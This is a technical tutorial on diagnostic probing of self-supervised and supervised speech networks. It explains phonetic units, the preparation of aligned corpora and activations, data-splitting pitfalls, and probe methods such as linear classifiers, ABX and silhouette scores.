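# Diagnostic probing of speech models: testing whether hidden layers encode phonemes, syllables, words and their boundaries

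## Speech units, speech networks and the idea of a probe

Diagnostic probing tests what information the hidden layers of a neural network encode. A researcher keeps a trained network's weights fixed and records its activations, the vectors that each layer produces for an input. A small separate model, the probe, is then trained to predict a known property of the input from those vectors. For speech networks, the properties are usually linguistic units (sounds, syllables, words) and the boundaries between them.

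Few of these networks are trained with labels for such units. A speech recognizer typically learns from recordings and their transcripts, and other networks learn from audio alone or from audio paired with pictures. Probing tests whether the units can still be decoded from the network's hidden layers.

### Sounds, syllables and words

A phone is a speech sound as someone pronounces it, and linguists write it in square brackets. A phoneme, written between slashes, is a category of sounds that distinguishes words in a language. *Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information* (Martin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023) uses the English words *peak*, *speak* and *beak*. The p of *peak* has a puff of air, [pʰ], and the p of *speak* does not, [p]. No two English words differ only in that puff, so [pʰ] and [p] are variants, or allophones, of one phoneme /p/. Swapping the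 first sound of *peak* for that of *beak* changes the word, so /p/ and /b/ are two phonemes. But English speakers often pronounce the /b/ of *beak* much like the [p] of *speak*. Outside its word, that phone could belong to either phoneme, so a network could encode the sound accurately without sorting it into the right category.

Phones group into syllables. The core of a syllable is its nucleus, which is nearly always a vowel. Any consonants before the nucleus form the onset, and any after it form the coda. In *dog*, an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025), [d] is the onset and [g] is the coda. *Strike* has three consonants in its onset, and *eggs* has no onset.

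Speech has no equivalent of the spaces between printed words. Silence is a poor guide to word boundaries, because speakers close their lips to pronounce a [b], which briefly cuts off the sound. Jurafsky and Martin print the waveform of someone saying "she just had a baby", in which both b's of *baby* show a stretch of near-silence, including the one in the middle of the word. Words also run into each other. Jurafsky and Martin transcribe a telephone conversation in which a speaker says "kind of in between", drops the d of *kind*, and attaches the v of *of* to the following *in*. This splits *of* across two syllables and puts the boundary between *of* and *in* inside the second syllable.

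### One phoneme, many sounds

The sound of a /d/ depends partly on the sound that follows it, because speakers prepare the next sound while they are still producing the current one. Phoneticians call this overlap coarticulation. It means that finding phonemes in a network takes more than matching sound patterns. Alishahi, Barking and Chrupała (2017), in *Encoding of phonology in a recurrent neural model of grounded speech*, describe a 1967 experiment on the syllables /di/ and /du/. Listeners easily noticed the difference between the two /d/ sounds when each was cut from its syllable, but they perceived the same consonant when they heard the whole syllables.

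The same sentence also differs acoustically between a mother and a father, and one speaker sounds different when tired, excited or in a hurry, as Räsänen (2026) points out in *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input*. Background noise and echo change the signal further. With all this variation, no fixed acoustic pattern corresponds to a phoneme. This is called the lack of invariance problem, which de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*.

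Human listeners nevertheless hear sharp boundaries between phonemes. The main difference between /ba/ and /pa/ is voice onset time, the delay between the release of the lips and the start of vocal fold vibration. In another 1967 experiment that Alishahi and colleagues describe, listeners heard a series of syllables in which this delay increased in steps. They reported /b/ below about 25 milliseconds and /p/ above it, with no uncertain zone between. A layer that only passed on the acoustics would preserve the gradual series and the differences between voices, whereas a layer organised by phoneme would group the many versions of /p/ together and apart from /b/, regardless of the speaker or the following vowel.

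A network trained without labels faces a further obstacle, because phonemes are defined by the words they distinguish, such as *bit* and *bat*, and words are themselves sequences of phonemes. Räsänen concludes that a learner is unlikely to acquire one level completely before starting on the other.

### From audio to activations

A digital recording is a list of air-pressure measurements, usually 16,000 per second in speech research. Many older networks receive acoustic features that a fixed formula computes from this list. DeepSpeech2, the recognizer that Belinkov and Glass (2017) probed in *Analyzing Hidden Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, takes a 20-millisecond window every 10 milliseconds and uses 161 numbers to describe the energy at different frequencies in each window. Each time step is called a frame.

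Newer networks often compute the frames themselves from the raw measurements, using convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides a set of small learned filters along the signal in steps of a fixed size, called the stride. The wav2vec 2.0 network (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) has seven such layers, with strides of 5, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2. The product of these strides is 320, so the layers produce one vector for every 320 measurements, or 20 milliseconds of audio. Each vector depends on 400 measurements, or 25 milliseconds. A consonant that lasts 80 milliseconds covers about four frames.

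The layers above use more of the audio surrounding each frame. Recurrent layers process the frames in order and carry a running state from one to the next. Bidirectional ones, as in DeepSpeech2, also process them in reverse. For each frame, a transformer layer computes a weighted mixture of the vectors of all frames in the recording, with weights that depend on the frames' content. The smaller version of wav2vec 2.0 has 12 transformer layers, each of which outputs 768 numbers per frame.

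In a recurrent or transformer layer, the vector at a given frame reflects surrounding sounds as well as the sound at that moment. If a probe detects /p/ from that vector, the evidence may have come from the vowel after the consonant or from the rest of the word.

### Networks by training goal

What a network is trained to predict affects which distinctions are useful to keep, and in which layers. The networks in the probing literature fall into four broad groups.

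Speech recognizers learn to turn audio into text. At every frame, DeepSpeech2 outputs probabilities for 29 symbols: the 26 letters, a space, an apostrophe and a blank. Merging repeated symbols and then deleting the blanks turns a frame-by-frame sequence into a transcript, and many sequences produce the same transcript. The model is trained with connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which raises the total probability of all the sequences that produce the correct transcript, so nobody has to mark where each letter begins in the audio. The targets are spellings, which are an imperfect guide to sound. Belinkov and Glass give the example of *bought*, where the network has to output a g that no one pronounces.

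Visually grounded speech models learn to match spoken descriptions with images, without any transcripts. In the network that Alishahi and colleagues studied, one branch turns an utterance into a vector and another does the same for an image. Training compares the cosine distance within a true pair, $d_{\text{true}}$, with the distance within a false pair, $d_{\text{false}}$, which keeps either the utterance or the image and replaces the other. Each comparison adds a penalty of

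$$\max(0,\ \alpha+d_{\text{true}}-d_{\text{false}})$$

and training minimises the sum of these penalties. A penalty disappears once the true pair is closer than the false one by the margin $\alpha$. Nothing in this formula mentions sounds or words. That was not so in the earliest systems of this kind, around 2000, which Chrupała (2021) surveys in *Visually grounded models of spoken language*. They received phoneme probabilities from a separately trained recognizer, so their phonemes were an ingredient and could not count as a discovery. Networks that learn directly from low-level audio features became common after 2015, when a public collection of 40,000 spoken image captions appeared.

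Self-supervised speech models learn from unlabelled audio by predicting parts of the signal that the training procedure hides. wav2vec 2.0 masks roughly half of the frames before they enter the transformer. It also converts the unmasked output of the convolutional layers into entries from a learned codebook, and these serve as targets. For a masked frame $t$ the training goal, called contrastive, is to make

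$$-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t,q_t)/\kappa)}{\sum_{\tilde q}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t,\tilde q)/\kappa)}$$

as small as possible. Here $c_t$ is the transformer's output, $q_t$ the true target, $\mathrm{sim}$ the cosine similarity and $\kappa$ a constant. The sum runs over the true target and 100 distractors from other masked frames of the same recording. Since the distractors share the speaker and the room, knowing the voice does little to single out the right answer.

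HuBERT (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) replaces the distractors with a fixed list of categories and trains in two rounds. Before the first round, a clustering algorithm sorts all frames into 100 groups by their MFCCs, a compact acoustic description. The network receives the audio with stretches masked out and predicts the group of each masked frame. For the second round, Hsu and colleagues cluster the activations of the first network's sixth transformer layer into 500 groups and train a second network, starting from random weights, on those labels. Because of this restart, *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* (Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) can compare the two rounds after equal amounts of training. The published HuBERT model is normally the second network, so its training targets come from the first network's internal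 vectors.

Language models that accept audio are the newest group. Most place a speech encoder before the language model, so probing the language model's layers alone cannot show which of the two parts extracted the phone information. Rahul, Shruthi B. S. and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, avoid this ambiguity by probing Gemma 4 12B, which has no speech encoder. It cuts the waveform into 40-millisecond pieces and maps each piece to a vector with a single linear step. All further processing happens in the language model's 48 layers.

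### A probe for /b/ and /p/

Suppose someone wants to know whether the sixth transformer layer of HuBERT separates /b/ from /p/. They need recordings with the start and end of every /b/ and /p/ marked. They run the recordings through the network with its weights frozen and, for each consonant, average the layer-6 vectors of the frames it covers. Each consonant is then represented by one labelled vector $h$ of 768 numbers.

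A linear classifier is fitted to the vectors from, say, forty speakers, with one weight for each of the 768 numbers and a constant. It computes $w\cdot h+c$ and labels the vector /p/ if the result is positive and /b/ otherwise. It is then tested on ten speakers who were not used in the fitting. If the test set has equal numbers of each consonant, guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. If the classifier reliably scores above that, the contrast is decodable from this layer, by this probe, relative to guessing.

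Testing a probe on new speakers matters because a classifier can rely on the characteristics of a particular voice. Martin and colleagues used recordings of isolated words by a single speaker. When one comparison gave the opposite of the expected result, they suspected that the speaker's own voice onset times were the cause, but they could not check this without more voices. The labels need equal care. A probe for phones should group the p of *speak* with the b of *beak*, since they sound alike, whereas a probe for phonemes should group the p of *speak* with the p of *peak*. Martin and colleagues trained both kinds of probe on the same vectors.

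Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes a probe in general as a function $g$ that maps $f_l(x)$, the activations at layer $l$ of a network $f$ with input $x$, to a property $z$. The score depends on the probe and the labelled data as well as on the network. Some probes compare distances between vectors instead of fitting a classifier, but their results still depend on the choice of data.

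### Decodable, learned, used

A good score for /b/ and /p/ invites three conclusions that need separate evidence.

The held-out score shows whether the property is decodable, provided that the baseline is sensible and the test speakers and words do not appear in the training data.

A probe can succeed on information that training did not produce, because the audio already contains much of the difference between /b/ and /p/, and a network with random weights passes some of it on. To show that training contributed, researchers have to run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network and on plain acoustic features, and find that the trained layers do better. Martin and colleagues included a HuBERT with random weights for this purpose, and another trained on non-speech sounds, which separates the effect of learning from speech from that of learning from audio in general.

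Even a perfect probe score is only correlational evidence that the network uses a property, because the probe was added after the network was trained and plays no part in its output. Belinkov describes experiments in which probes recovered a property that could not have helped the network with its own task. Showing that the network uses a property requires altering the activations and checking whether the output changes as expected. The difference between encoding a property and using it matters in practice for audio language models. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) reports a strong signal for prosody, the melody and rhythm of speech, in the audio pathway of three such models, and argues that the models underuse it. Rahul and colleagues accordingly present their results on Gemma as a map of what information is accessible and leave causal tests to later work.

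### From 2017 to training checkpoints

Belinkov traces probing classifiers to work on word vectors in 2015, with a similar proposal for computer vision a year later. A few studies had already analysed networks trained to recognise phonemes, but in 2017 Belinkov and Glass probed a speech recogniser whose training transcripts were all in ordinary spelling, and Alishahi and colleagues probed a network trained only on images and synthetic speech. Both studies compared layers of a fully trained network. After 2020, researchers turned to wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT and more often used untrained networks for comparison. Studies from 2026 also examine how encoding changes during training. De Heer Kloots and colleagues trained six wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT models on 831 hours of Dutch and probed copies saved during training for nine kinds of structure, from acoustics to syntax. Tanibata and colleagues did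 the same with English for five properties, including phoneme identity and phone boundaries, starting from a copy saved after 100 training updates.

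## Preparing the recordings, labels and activations

The probe for /b/ and /p/ needed recordings with the start and end of every consonant marked. Producing such a data set involves several decisions, most of which can change a probe's score even if the network stays the same.

### Choosing a corpus

Many phone probes use TIMIT, which contains recordings of 630 speakers from eight US dialect regions reading English sentences. Annotators marked the phones by hand from the audio, which limited the size of the corpus. McAuliffe, Gunter and colleagues (2026), in *Montreal Forced Aligner and the state of speech-to-text alignment in 2026*, count 5.4 hours and about 216,000 phones. Buckeye covers conversational speech, with 40 speakers and 17 hours of hand-corrected labels.

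TIMIT gives a stop consonant such as [b] two labels, one for the closure of the lips and one for the burst that follows. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d] - [t] + [p]*, merged the two labels. Chu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FA-Bench*, a comparison of alignment tools, counted the closure as silence. Under that convention, a probe for /b/ and /p/ never receives the closure, even though vocal fold vibration during the closure helps to tell them apart.

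Word probes need more speech than TIMIT contains. For *What Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Know About Words?*, Pasad, Chien and colleagues (2024) took 364,000 spoken words, covering 9,900 different ones, from the audiobook corpus LibriSpeech. The word and phone times for LibriSpeech come from software, so they contain errors. The sample came from the training portions of LibriSpeech, which the smaller wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT models were also trained on, so probing those models with it tests them on audio they have already processed.

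Synthetic speech gives researchers more control. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-wise Minimal Pair Probing Reveals Contextual Grammatical-Conceptual Hierarchy in Speech Representations*, synthesized 116,300 pairs of sentences that differ in a single word or ending, all in one voice. A synthesizer can also output the exact timing of each sound, which removes alignment error if the researcher saves it. But a clean studio voice lacks most of the variation that makes phonemes hard to find, and He, Wang and colleagues warn that results might differ for spontaneous or noisy speech.

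Restricting the data to one human speaker removes differences between voices and keeps natural pronunciation. De Heer Kloots and colleagues used a single male reader of Dutch audiobooks and kept his recordings out of the networks' training data. However, such a data set cannot show whether a network represents a phoneme the same way across voices. In *Self-Supervised Speech Representations are More Phonetic than Semantic*, Choi, Pasad and colleagues (2024) repeated their comparison of word pairs within each of five speakers and got nearly the same results as with the set that mixed speakers.

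### Obtaining the times

Forced alignment starts from a recording and its transcript. The aligner converts the transcript into a sequence of phones by looking up each word in a pronunciation dictionary. An acoustic model then scores how well each stretch of audio fits each phone, and the aligner picks the boundaries that give the best total score while keeping the phones in order.

The most widely used tool is the Montreal Forced Aligner (MFA). Its developers, McAuliffe and colleagues, compared version 3.0's boundaries with hand-corrected ones. With the American English model, the mean error for phone boundaries was 12.1 milliseconds on TIMIT and 13.9 on Buckeye. On TIMIT, 62 percent of boundaries fell within 10 milliseconds of the hand-corrected ones, 84 percent within 25 and 97 percent within 50. MFA is less accurate on telephone conversation. In *Where Words Begin and End* (2026), it placed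 64.2 percent of word boundaries within 20 milliseconds on recordings from real landlines, but the mean error was 36.5 milliseconds because a few boundaries were badly wrong.

Large alignment errors often have an identifiable cause. McAuliffe and colleagues note that a word missing from the transcript usually causes only local errors but sometimes misaligns a whole utterance. *Tradition or Innovation* (2024) attributes a very high mean error on Buckeye to input files several minutes long, over which the predicted times may have drifted. McAuliffe and colleagues cut Buckeye at silences of 300 milliseconds before aligning it. MFA also reports quality measures for every utterance, so a researcher can inspect the worst ones first.

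Some tools consistently time words too early or too late. Chu and colleagues found that the speech recognizer Whisper times words about 150 milliseconds early, and that several commercial services time them more than 50 milliseconds late. Random errors make a unit's boundaries less precise, whereas a 150-millisecond shift moves the label by seven or eight frames, often onto a different sound.

Even a perfectly timed label can identify the wrong sound, because the aligner takes its phones from a dictionary. If the dictionary lists only the full form of "kind of", the aligner will label a [d] even for the speaker who dropped it. Chu and colleagues report that 58.7 percent of spoken words in Buckeye differ from their dictionary pronunciation. They also compared hand transcriptions with the phones that aligners derived from the correct words, and found error rates of 26 to 36 percent on clean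 audio. Part of this error comes from conventions such as TIMIT's separate closures. Adding noise to the audio barely changed the error rates for most systems, which suggests that the dictionary is the source.

Dictionary labels are closer to phonemes than to phones, which changes what a probe tests. When a speaker drops a /d/, the probe is scored as wrong if it correctly detects no [d], and as right if it infers the /d/ from the rest of the word. A study of the sounds speakers actually pronounce needs hand transcription.

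Syllable times usually take one more step to obtain. De Heer Kloots and colleagues aligned phones and words automatically, then took syllable divisions from CELEX, a lexical database. Syllables obtained this way inherit the phones' timing errors and can also differ from the ones actually spoken, as when a speaker pronounces the v of *of* as part of the next syllable.

### From milliseconds to frames

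A 65-millisecond phone covers about three frames at a step of 20 milliseconds ($65/20=3.25$). The exact number depends on where the phone falls and on the rule for assigning frames. A common rule assigns a frame to a phone if the frame's centre lies between the phone's start and end. In wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, frames are 25 milliseconds long and start 20 milliseconds apart, so the centre of frame $i$, counting from zero, is at $20i+12.5$ milliseconds.

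A phone lasting from 1,240 to 1,305 milliseconds includes frames 62, 63 and 64, whose centres are at 1,252.5, 1,272.5 and 1,292.5 milliseconds. If the whole phone came 10 milliseconds later, it would also include frame 65, centred at 1,312.5. Counting every frame step the phone touches, instead of frame centres, would give it four or five frames, depending on where it started.

In the same example, a typical alignment error might place the end of the phone 12 milliseconds too late, at 1,317. Frame 65 would then be labelled as part of this phone although it belongs to the next one, and a quarter of the frames labelled as this phone would be mislabelled. The same error in a 200-millisecond vowel would affect one frame in ten or eleven. Alignment errors therefore affect short consonants most, and the low scores of these consonants may reflect labelling errors more than the network.

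Coarser steps make this worse. AV-HuBERT, a relative of HuBERT trained on video of people talking, has 40-millisecond frames, so the same phone gets one or two. Pasad and colleagues left it out of their word-boundary test because its step exceeded the 20-millisecond error they allowed. Phones shorter than one step may contain no frame centre. The researcher has to assign such phones the nearest frame or drop them, and should count how many there are.

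### One frame, one unit or the whole utterance

A probe can take each frame as a separate example, which suits boundaries and other properties that change quickly. For phones, syllables and words, most studies average each unit's frames into one vector. Averaging reduces the effect of a single mislabelled frame, but it discards the order of the frames.

The edges of a unit are its least reliable part because alignment errors and coarticulation both affect them. *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model* (2021) therefore averages only the central third of each phone to get its vector, which leaves a single frame for a 65-millisecond phone.

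Pasad and colleagues tested which frames of a spoken word carry information about its identity. They took about 7,000 spoken examples of 500 words and represented each example by a single frame, by the average of one quarter of its frames, or by the average of all its frames. They then measured how strongly these vectors correlated with word identity. The centre frame and the two middle quarters did as well as the full average. When they tested whether two recordings contained the same word, the second quarter alone beat the full average for the smaller wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT models.

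The choice also affects comparisons between networks. In the same study, differences between models shrank when Pasad and colleagues replaced the averages with a procedure that matches two words frame by frame. Averaging had caused some of wav2vec 2.0's apparent weakness at telling words apart.

An average over the whole utterance can show whether the utterance contains a certain word or is grammatical, but it loses the position of each phone. In a four-second sentence of 200 frames, our 65-millisecond phone contributes 1.5 percent of the average. He et al. found that the average worked better for grammaticality than any single frame taken from the start, the end or three points in between.

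### Cutting before or after the network

To get activations for the word *speak* in the middle of a sentence, a researcher can cut the word out of the recording and give the network only that clip, or run the whole sentence through the network and then select the frames that fall within the word. Choi and colleagues (2024) call the first method audio slicing and the second feature slicing.

Under feature slicing, a frame carries information from outside the unit. In *Effective Context in Neural Speech Models* (2025), Meng, Goldwater and Tang measured how much by gradually shortening the audio around a frame and tracking how far the output changed and how many more errors a phone probe made. For HuBERT, they concluded that the useful context extends about two seconds on either side. An untrained transformer uses a much narrower stretch. The audio at the frame's own position has by far the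 most influence, but the influence of other frames grows up to about layer 7. If a probe's score rises through the layers, the rise may therefore partly reflect better access to neighbouring frames. According to *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026), a single frame holds the previous, current and next phone in separate directions.

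He et al. trained linear probes to tell acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones, using pairs such as "A spotlight worries Jason" and the ungrammatical "A spotlight worry Jason". They trained a probe on individual frames at each position they sampled, from one second before the start of the critical word to one second after it. In HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM (a HuBERT variant trained with added noise and overlapping speech), accuracy on syntax peaked 500 to 600 milliseconds before the critical word began. In Whisper and the audio language model Qwen-Audio, the accuracy curve was flatter and peaked around the start of the word or shortly after.

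He and colleagues suggest that the self-supervised models learn to anticipate coming sounds from coarticulation, but they accept that their peaks do not prove this. These networks process the whole sentence at once, so a frame half a second before *worry* can contain information from *worry* itself. They agree that a proper test would have to hide the later audio. They took their word times from the aligner WhisperX, whose mean error on TIMIT was 37 milliseconds in Chu and colleagues' evaluation and 110 milliseconds in McAuliffe and colleagues', which used different scoring rules. Errors of that size blur the curve but are too small to explain a peak so far from the word.

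Slicing a unit's features from a full recording's activations cannot by itself show that a probe's evidence came from that unit. Slicing the audio before running the model can, but it also removes real cues. In *apply*, the preceding vowel and the partly voiceless [l] both help to identify the [pʰ], as Choi and colleagues (2026) point out. The clip may also be far shorter than the training audio. De Heer Kloots and colleagues trained their networks on segments of 2 to 20 seconds, whereas a 65-millisecond clip gives a transformer almost no context to combine.

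The two slicing methods can also give different distances between vectors. In the 2024 study, feature slicing produced cosine similarities close to 1 for all word pairs, related or not. A trained probe may still separate such vectors, but a method that relies on raw distance may fail. Running both kinds of slicing on the same units is the most informative option, because the difference between the scores shows how much they depend on context.

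### Splitting the data

A test set is useful only if the probe cannot score well on it by memorizing the training data. The most basic mistake is to shuffle all frames and put 80 percent in the training set. Adjacent frames are nearly identical, and when a phone has three frames, the chance that a test frame has at least one of the other two in the training set is $1-0.2^2$, or 96 percent. The probe can then score well by matching test frames to their neighbours in the training set. Putting all frames from an utterance in the same set prevents this.

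Splitting the data by utterance still leaves the same speakers in both the training and test sets, and speech models encode speakers' voices well. Chiu, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, trained a small probe to identify the speaker in data from 1,327 people. At the best layer of each of 11 models, the probe was correct on 76 to 100 percent of 200 test utterances. If one speaker supplied most of the /p/ examples and another most of the /b/ examples, a probe could distinguish them by voice and ignore the consonant.

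Overlap between training and test speakers can cause a subtler problem in tests of pitch. Tanibata and colleagues labelled each frame high or low by comparing its pitch with the speaker's median. A probe tested on speakers from its training data can learn their medians and classify frames from absolute pitch, so they reserved 6 of 20 speakers for testing. TIMIT has a standard split by speaker, but Buckeye does not, and Chu and colleagues point out that some papers test on speakers that others use for training.

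Even when the test set contains only new speakers, they may say words that appear in the training set. Every TIMIT speaker reads the same two dialect sentences, so Tanibata and colleagues removed those sentences for their phoneme probe. If they had been kept, a probe using feature slicing could have identified phonemes by recognizing whole words from training.

To probe for syllable types, such as consonant–vowel (CV) or consonant–vowel–consonant (CVC), De Heer Kloots and colleagues chose five syllables for each of 20 types and kept the syllables in the training and test sets separate. Otherwise, a probe could learn that [də] is labelled CV without using any information about consonants and vowels. They also kept the training and test words separate when probing for parts of speech. A probe for word identity cannot predict a word it was never trained on, so for that test they used ten recordings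 of each of 250 words and divided the recordings between the training and test sets.

### Rare classes and uneven scales

Some speech sounds occur more often than others, and fewer frames contain a boundary than not. TIMIT has 216,000 phones in 5.4 hours, an average of one boundary every 90 milliseconds, so about 22 percent of 20-millisecond frames contain one. A probe that always predicts "no boundary" is therefore right about 78 percent of the time.

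One remedy is to weight the training examples. With $N$ examples in $K$ classes, of which class $c$ has $n_c$, the usual balanced weight is

$$w_c=\frac{N}{K\,n_c}$$

For the boundary task, this gives boundary frames a weight of about 2.2 and other frames about 0.6, so the two classes have equal total weight. Tanibata and colleagues used balanced weights for phonemes and boundaries. De Heer Kloots and colleagues instead sampled 50 instances of each of 37 phones, which is simple but leaves only 1,850 examples.

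Weighting cannot make up for having only a handful of examples of a class. In the 2026 study, Choi and colleagues dropped phones with fewer than 50 examples. This reduced TIMIT from 47 phones to 43, but it cut VoxAngeles, a hand-segmented collection from 95 languages, from 567 to 57. Researchers might choose such a corpus for its rare sounds, but they would learn little about those sounds after a cut like this. Merging classes is less drastic. Tanibata and colleagues, for example, reduced TIMIT's 61 labels to 39 and left out silence.

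The last step is to put the dimensions of the activations on a common scale. Dimensions that vary far more than others can dominate a distance or distort a probe that penalizes large weights. Standardization replaces each value $h_j$ with $(h_j-\mu_j)/\sigma_j$, where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of dimension $j$. Both should come from the training data alone, since using the test data would leak information about it. Pasad and colleagues instead standardized within each sentence when they looked for word boundaries. That also removes anything constant throughout the sentence, including part of the speaker's voice, so every network compared needs to be standardized the same way.

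### Faults and their symptoms

| Fault | Symptom |
|---|---|
| The aligner is consistently early or late | Scores improve when all labels move by one or more frames |
| The transcript is wrong, or times drift in a long file | A few utterances score near chance while the others do well |
| Dictionary phones replace the sounds actually spoken | Errors cluster in casually pronounced words, at every layer |
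| Frames are too coarse for the units | Short phones score far below long ones, or have no frames |
| Frames from one utterance appear in both training and test data | The score drops sharply when whole utterances are held out |
| Training and test data share speakers | The score drops on new voices |
| Training and test data share words or syllables | The score drops on new words, even from familiar speakers |
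| Context leaks into the unit's frames | The probe also succeeds on frames outside the unit, and does worse after audio slicing |
| One class dominates | Accuracy is high, but the probe rarely predicts the rare classes |
| Dimensions have very uneven scales | Cosine similarities are all close to 1, or results change greatly after standardization |

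## Choosing the probe and the score

A researcher who has labelled vectors for every /b/ and /p/ still has to choose how to test whether the two groups differ. The common tests can disagree about the same layer, partly because some use the labels to search for directions in the activations that separate the groups, while others measure the distances between the unmodified vectors. A linear classifier can rely on 10 of a layer's 768 numbers and ignore the rest. A plain distance uses all 768, so differences between voices may hide the difference between /b/ and /p/.

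### Classifiers

To tell $K$ phones apart, a linear classifier computes one score per phone from the activation $h$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(k\mid h)=\frac{\exp(w_k\cdot h+b_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(w_j\cdot h+b_j)}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w_k$ and constants $b_k$ to minimise the sum of $-\log p$ for the correct phones. This is multinomial logistic regression, which has 29,991 parameters for 39 phones and 768 numbers per vector. A linear support vector machine (SVM) also separates classes with flat boundaries, but its training maximises the margin between the boundaries and the nearest examples.

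A linear probe is suited to testing whether a weighted sum of a layer's activations, which the next layer could compute, is enough to recover the phone. *Categorize Early, Integrate Late* (2026) calls this linear accessibility and distinguishes it from the total information in the layer, which a linear probe can underestimate.

A small multilayer network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), adds a hidden layer:

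$$p(\cdot\mid h)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2\,g(W_1h)\big)$$

The softmax again converts scores to probabilities, and $g$ replaces negative numbers with zero, which allows curved boundaries between classes. With 200 hidden neurons and constants in both layers, the probe for 39 phones has 161,639 parameters. *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (2026) used a hidden layer of this size to study speakers of African American English, who may pronounce *test* without its final [t]. It kept the probe small and did not tune its architecture, so that differences in score would reflect the activations more than the probe.

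A nearest-neighbour classifier has no weights to train. It stores the labelled training vectors and gives each test vector the most common label among the $k$ closest. Khorrami and Räsänen (2021), in *Can phones, syllables, and words emerge as side-products of cross-situational audiovisual learning?*, set $k$ to 15. This method can recognise a phone whose examples form several separate clusters, such as one for each following vowel. But it needs many examples of each phone, since a rare phone will seldom be the most common label among 15 neighbours. It is also affected by any problem with the distance measure, including dimensions on uneven scales.

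### Clusters and triples

Purity shows whether phones are the most prominent grouping in a layer. The k-means algorithm sorts the vectors into $K$ clusters without seeing the labels, by repeatedly assigning each vector to the nearest cluster centre and moving each centre to the mean of its vectors. Khorrami and Räsänen then matched clusters to phones one at a time, starting with the cluster that had the largest share of a single phone. If $\pi(c)$ is the phone matched to cluster $c$, the score is

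$$\text{purity}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\frac{n_{c,\pi(c)}}{n_c}$$

where $n_c$ counts the vectors in the cluster and $n_{c,\pi(c)}$ counts those of the matched phone. In one of their networks, trained on images and synthetic captions, phone purity reached nearly 0.3, compared with 0.16 for the acoustic input.

Purity can be low even when a classifier does well, because k-means follows the largest differences in the data, which may be between speakers. Purity also depends on where the cluster centres start. When Khorrami and Räsänen started each centre at the true mean of a category, purity generally rose by 0.1 to 0.3, though the pattern across layers stayed the same.

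The ABX test also needs no training. Take recordings of the words *be*, *me* and *my*, with *my* as the test item $x$. It shares its consonant with *me*, which is therefore $a$, and *be* is $b$. Suppose that in some layer the distance from *my* to *me* is 0.31 and the distance from *my* to *be* is 0.42 (both numbers are invented). The item from the same category is closer, so the triple scores 1. If the distances were 0.42 and 0.31 instead, it would score 0, and a tie would score one half. Poli, Chemla and Dupoux (2025), in *fastabx*, write the average over a set $\mathcal C$ of triples as

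$$D=\frac{1}{|\mathcal C|}\sum_{(a,b,x)\in\mathcal C}\Big(\mathbb 1[d(a,x)<d(b,x)]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb 1[d(a,x)=d(b,x)]\Big)$$

where $\mathbb 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Chance is 0.5, and many papers report the error rate, $1-D$.

ABX is useful because the researcher controls which properties the items in each triple share. *Be* and *me* share a vowel that *my* lacks, so a layer that represents only vowels cannot tell which of them matches *my*. In Poli and colleagues' terms, the test is ON the consonant and ACROSS the vowel. A property that all three items share is a BY condition. The standard phoneme test compares recordings such as /bag/ and /beg/, with the same neighbouring sounds in all three items. The speaker of $x$ is either the same as the speaker of $a$ and $b$ or different.

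Items of different lengths need either averaging or alignment. Dynamic time warping finds the cheapest way to match two sequences of frames in order. If $\delta(m,n)$ is the distance between frame $m$ of one item and frame $n$ of the other, the cheapest match that ends with this pair costs

$$C(m,n)=\delta(m,n)+\min\{C(m-1,n-1),\ C(m,n-1),\ C(m-1,n)\}$$

Small errors in preparing the items can go unnoticed for years. For example, Poli and colleagues found that a popular earlier ABX program had been cutting one frame from the end of every item.

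### Silhouette scores after a fitted projection

A silhouette score measures how well separated the categories are. For one vector, let $a$ be its mean distance to the other vectors of its own phone, and $b$ its mean distance to those of the nearest other phone:

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

If $a$ is 0.2 and $b$ is 0.5, the score is 0.6. Scores range from −1 to 1. A negative score means the vector is closer to another phone than to its own.

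Researchers often compute the score after linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which uses the labels to find directions $w$ that make

$$\frac{w^\top S_B\,w}{w^\top S_W\,w}$$

as large as possible. $S_B$ describes the variation between the means of the phones, and $S_W$ the variation within each phone. With $K$ phones, LDA gives at most $K-1$ such directions.

De Heer Kloots and colleagues used this combination to follow networks through training. They cite evidence that classification accuracy is less sensitive to subtle differences between training checkpoints. Accuracy stops rising once every vector is on the correct side of a boundary, while the silhouette can keep rising as the groups move farther apart.

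Comparing scores obtained with and without labels is also informative. De Heer Kloots, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *What do self-supervised speech models know about Dutch?*, compared wav2vec 2.0 models trained on Dutch, on English and on 23 languages. They reduced the vectors for 37 Dutch phones to 36 dimensions, once with LDA, which uses the labels, and once with principal component analysis (PCA), which ignores them and keeps the directions of greatest variance. The Dutch model had a clear advantage after LDA and with a logistic probe. Its advantage was much less clear after PCA and in an ABX test with more than 222,000 triples from audiobooks. They suggest that the phonetic information specific to Dutch occupies a small part of the activation space. If they had run only ABX, they might have concluded that the training language hardly mattered for phones.

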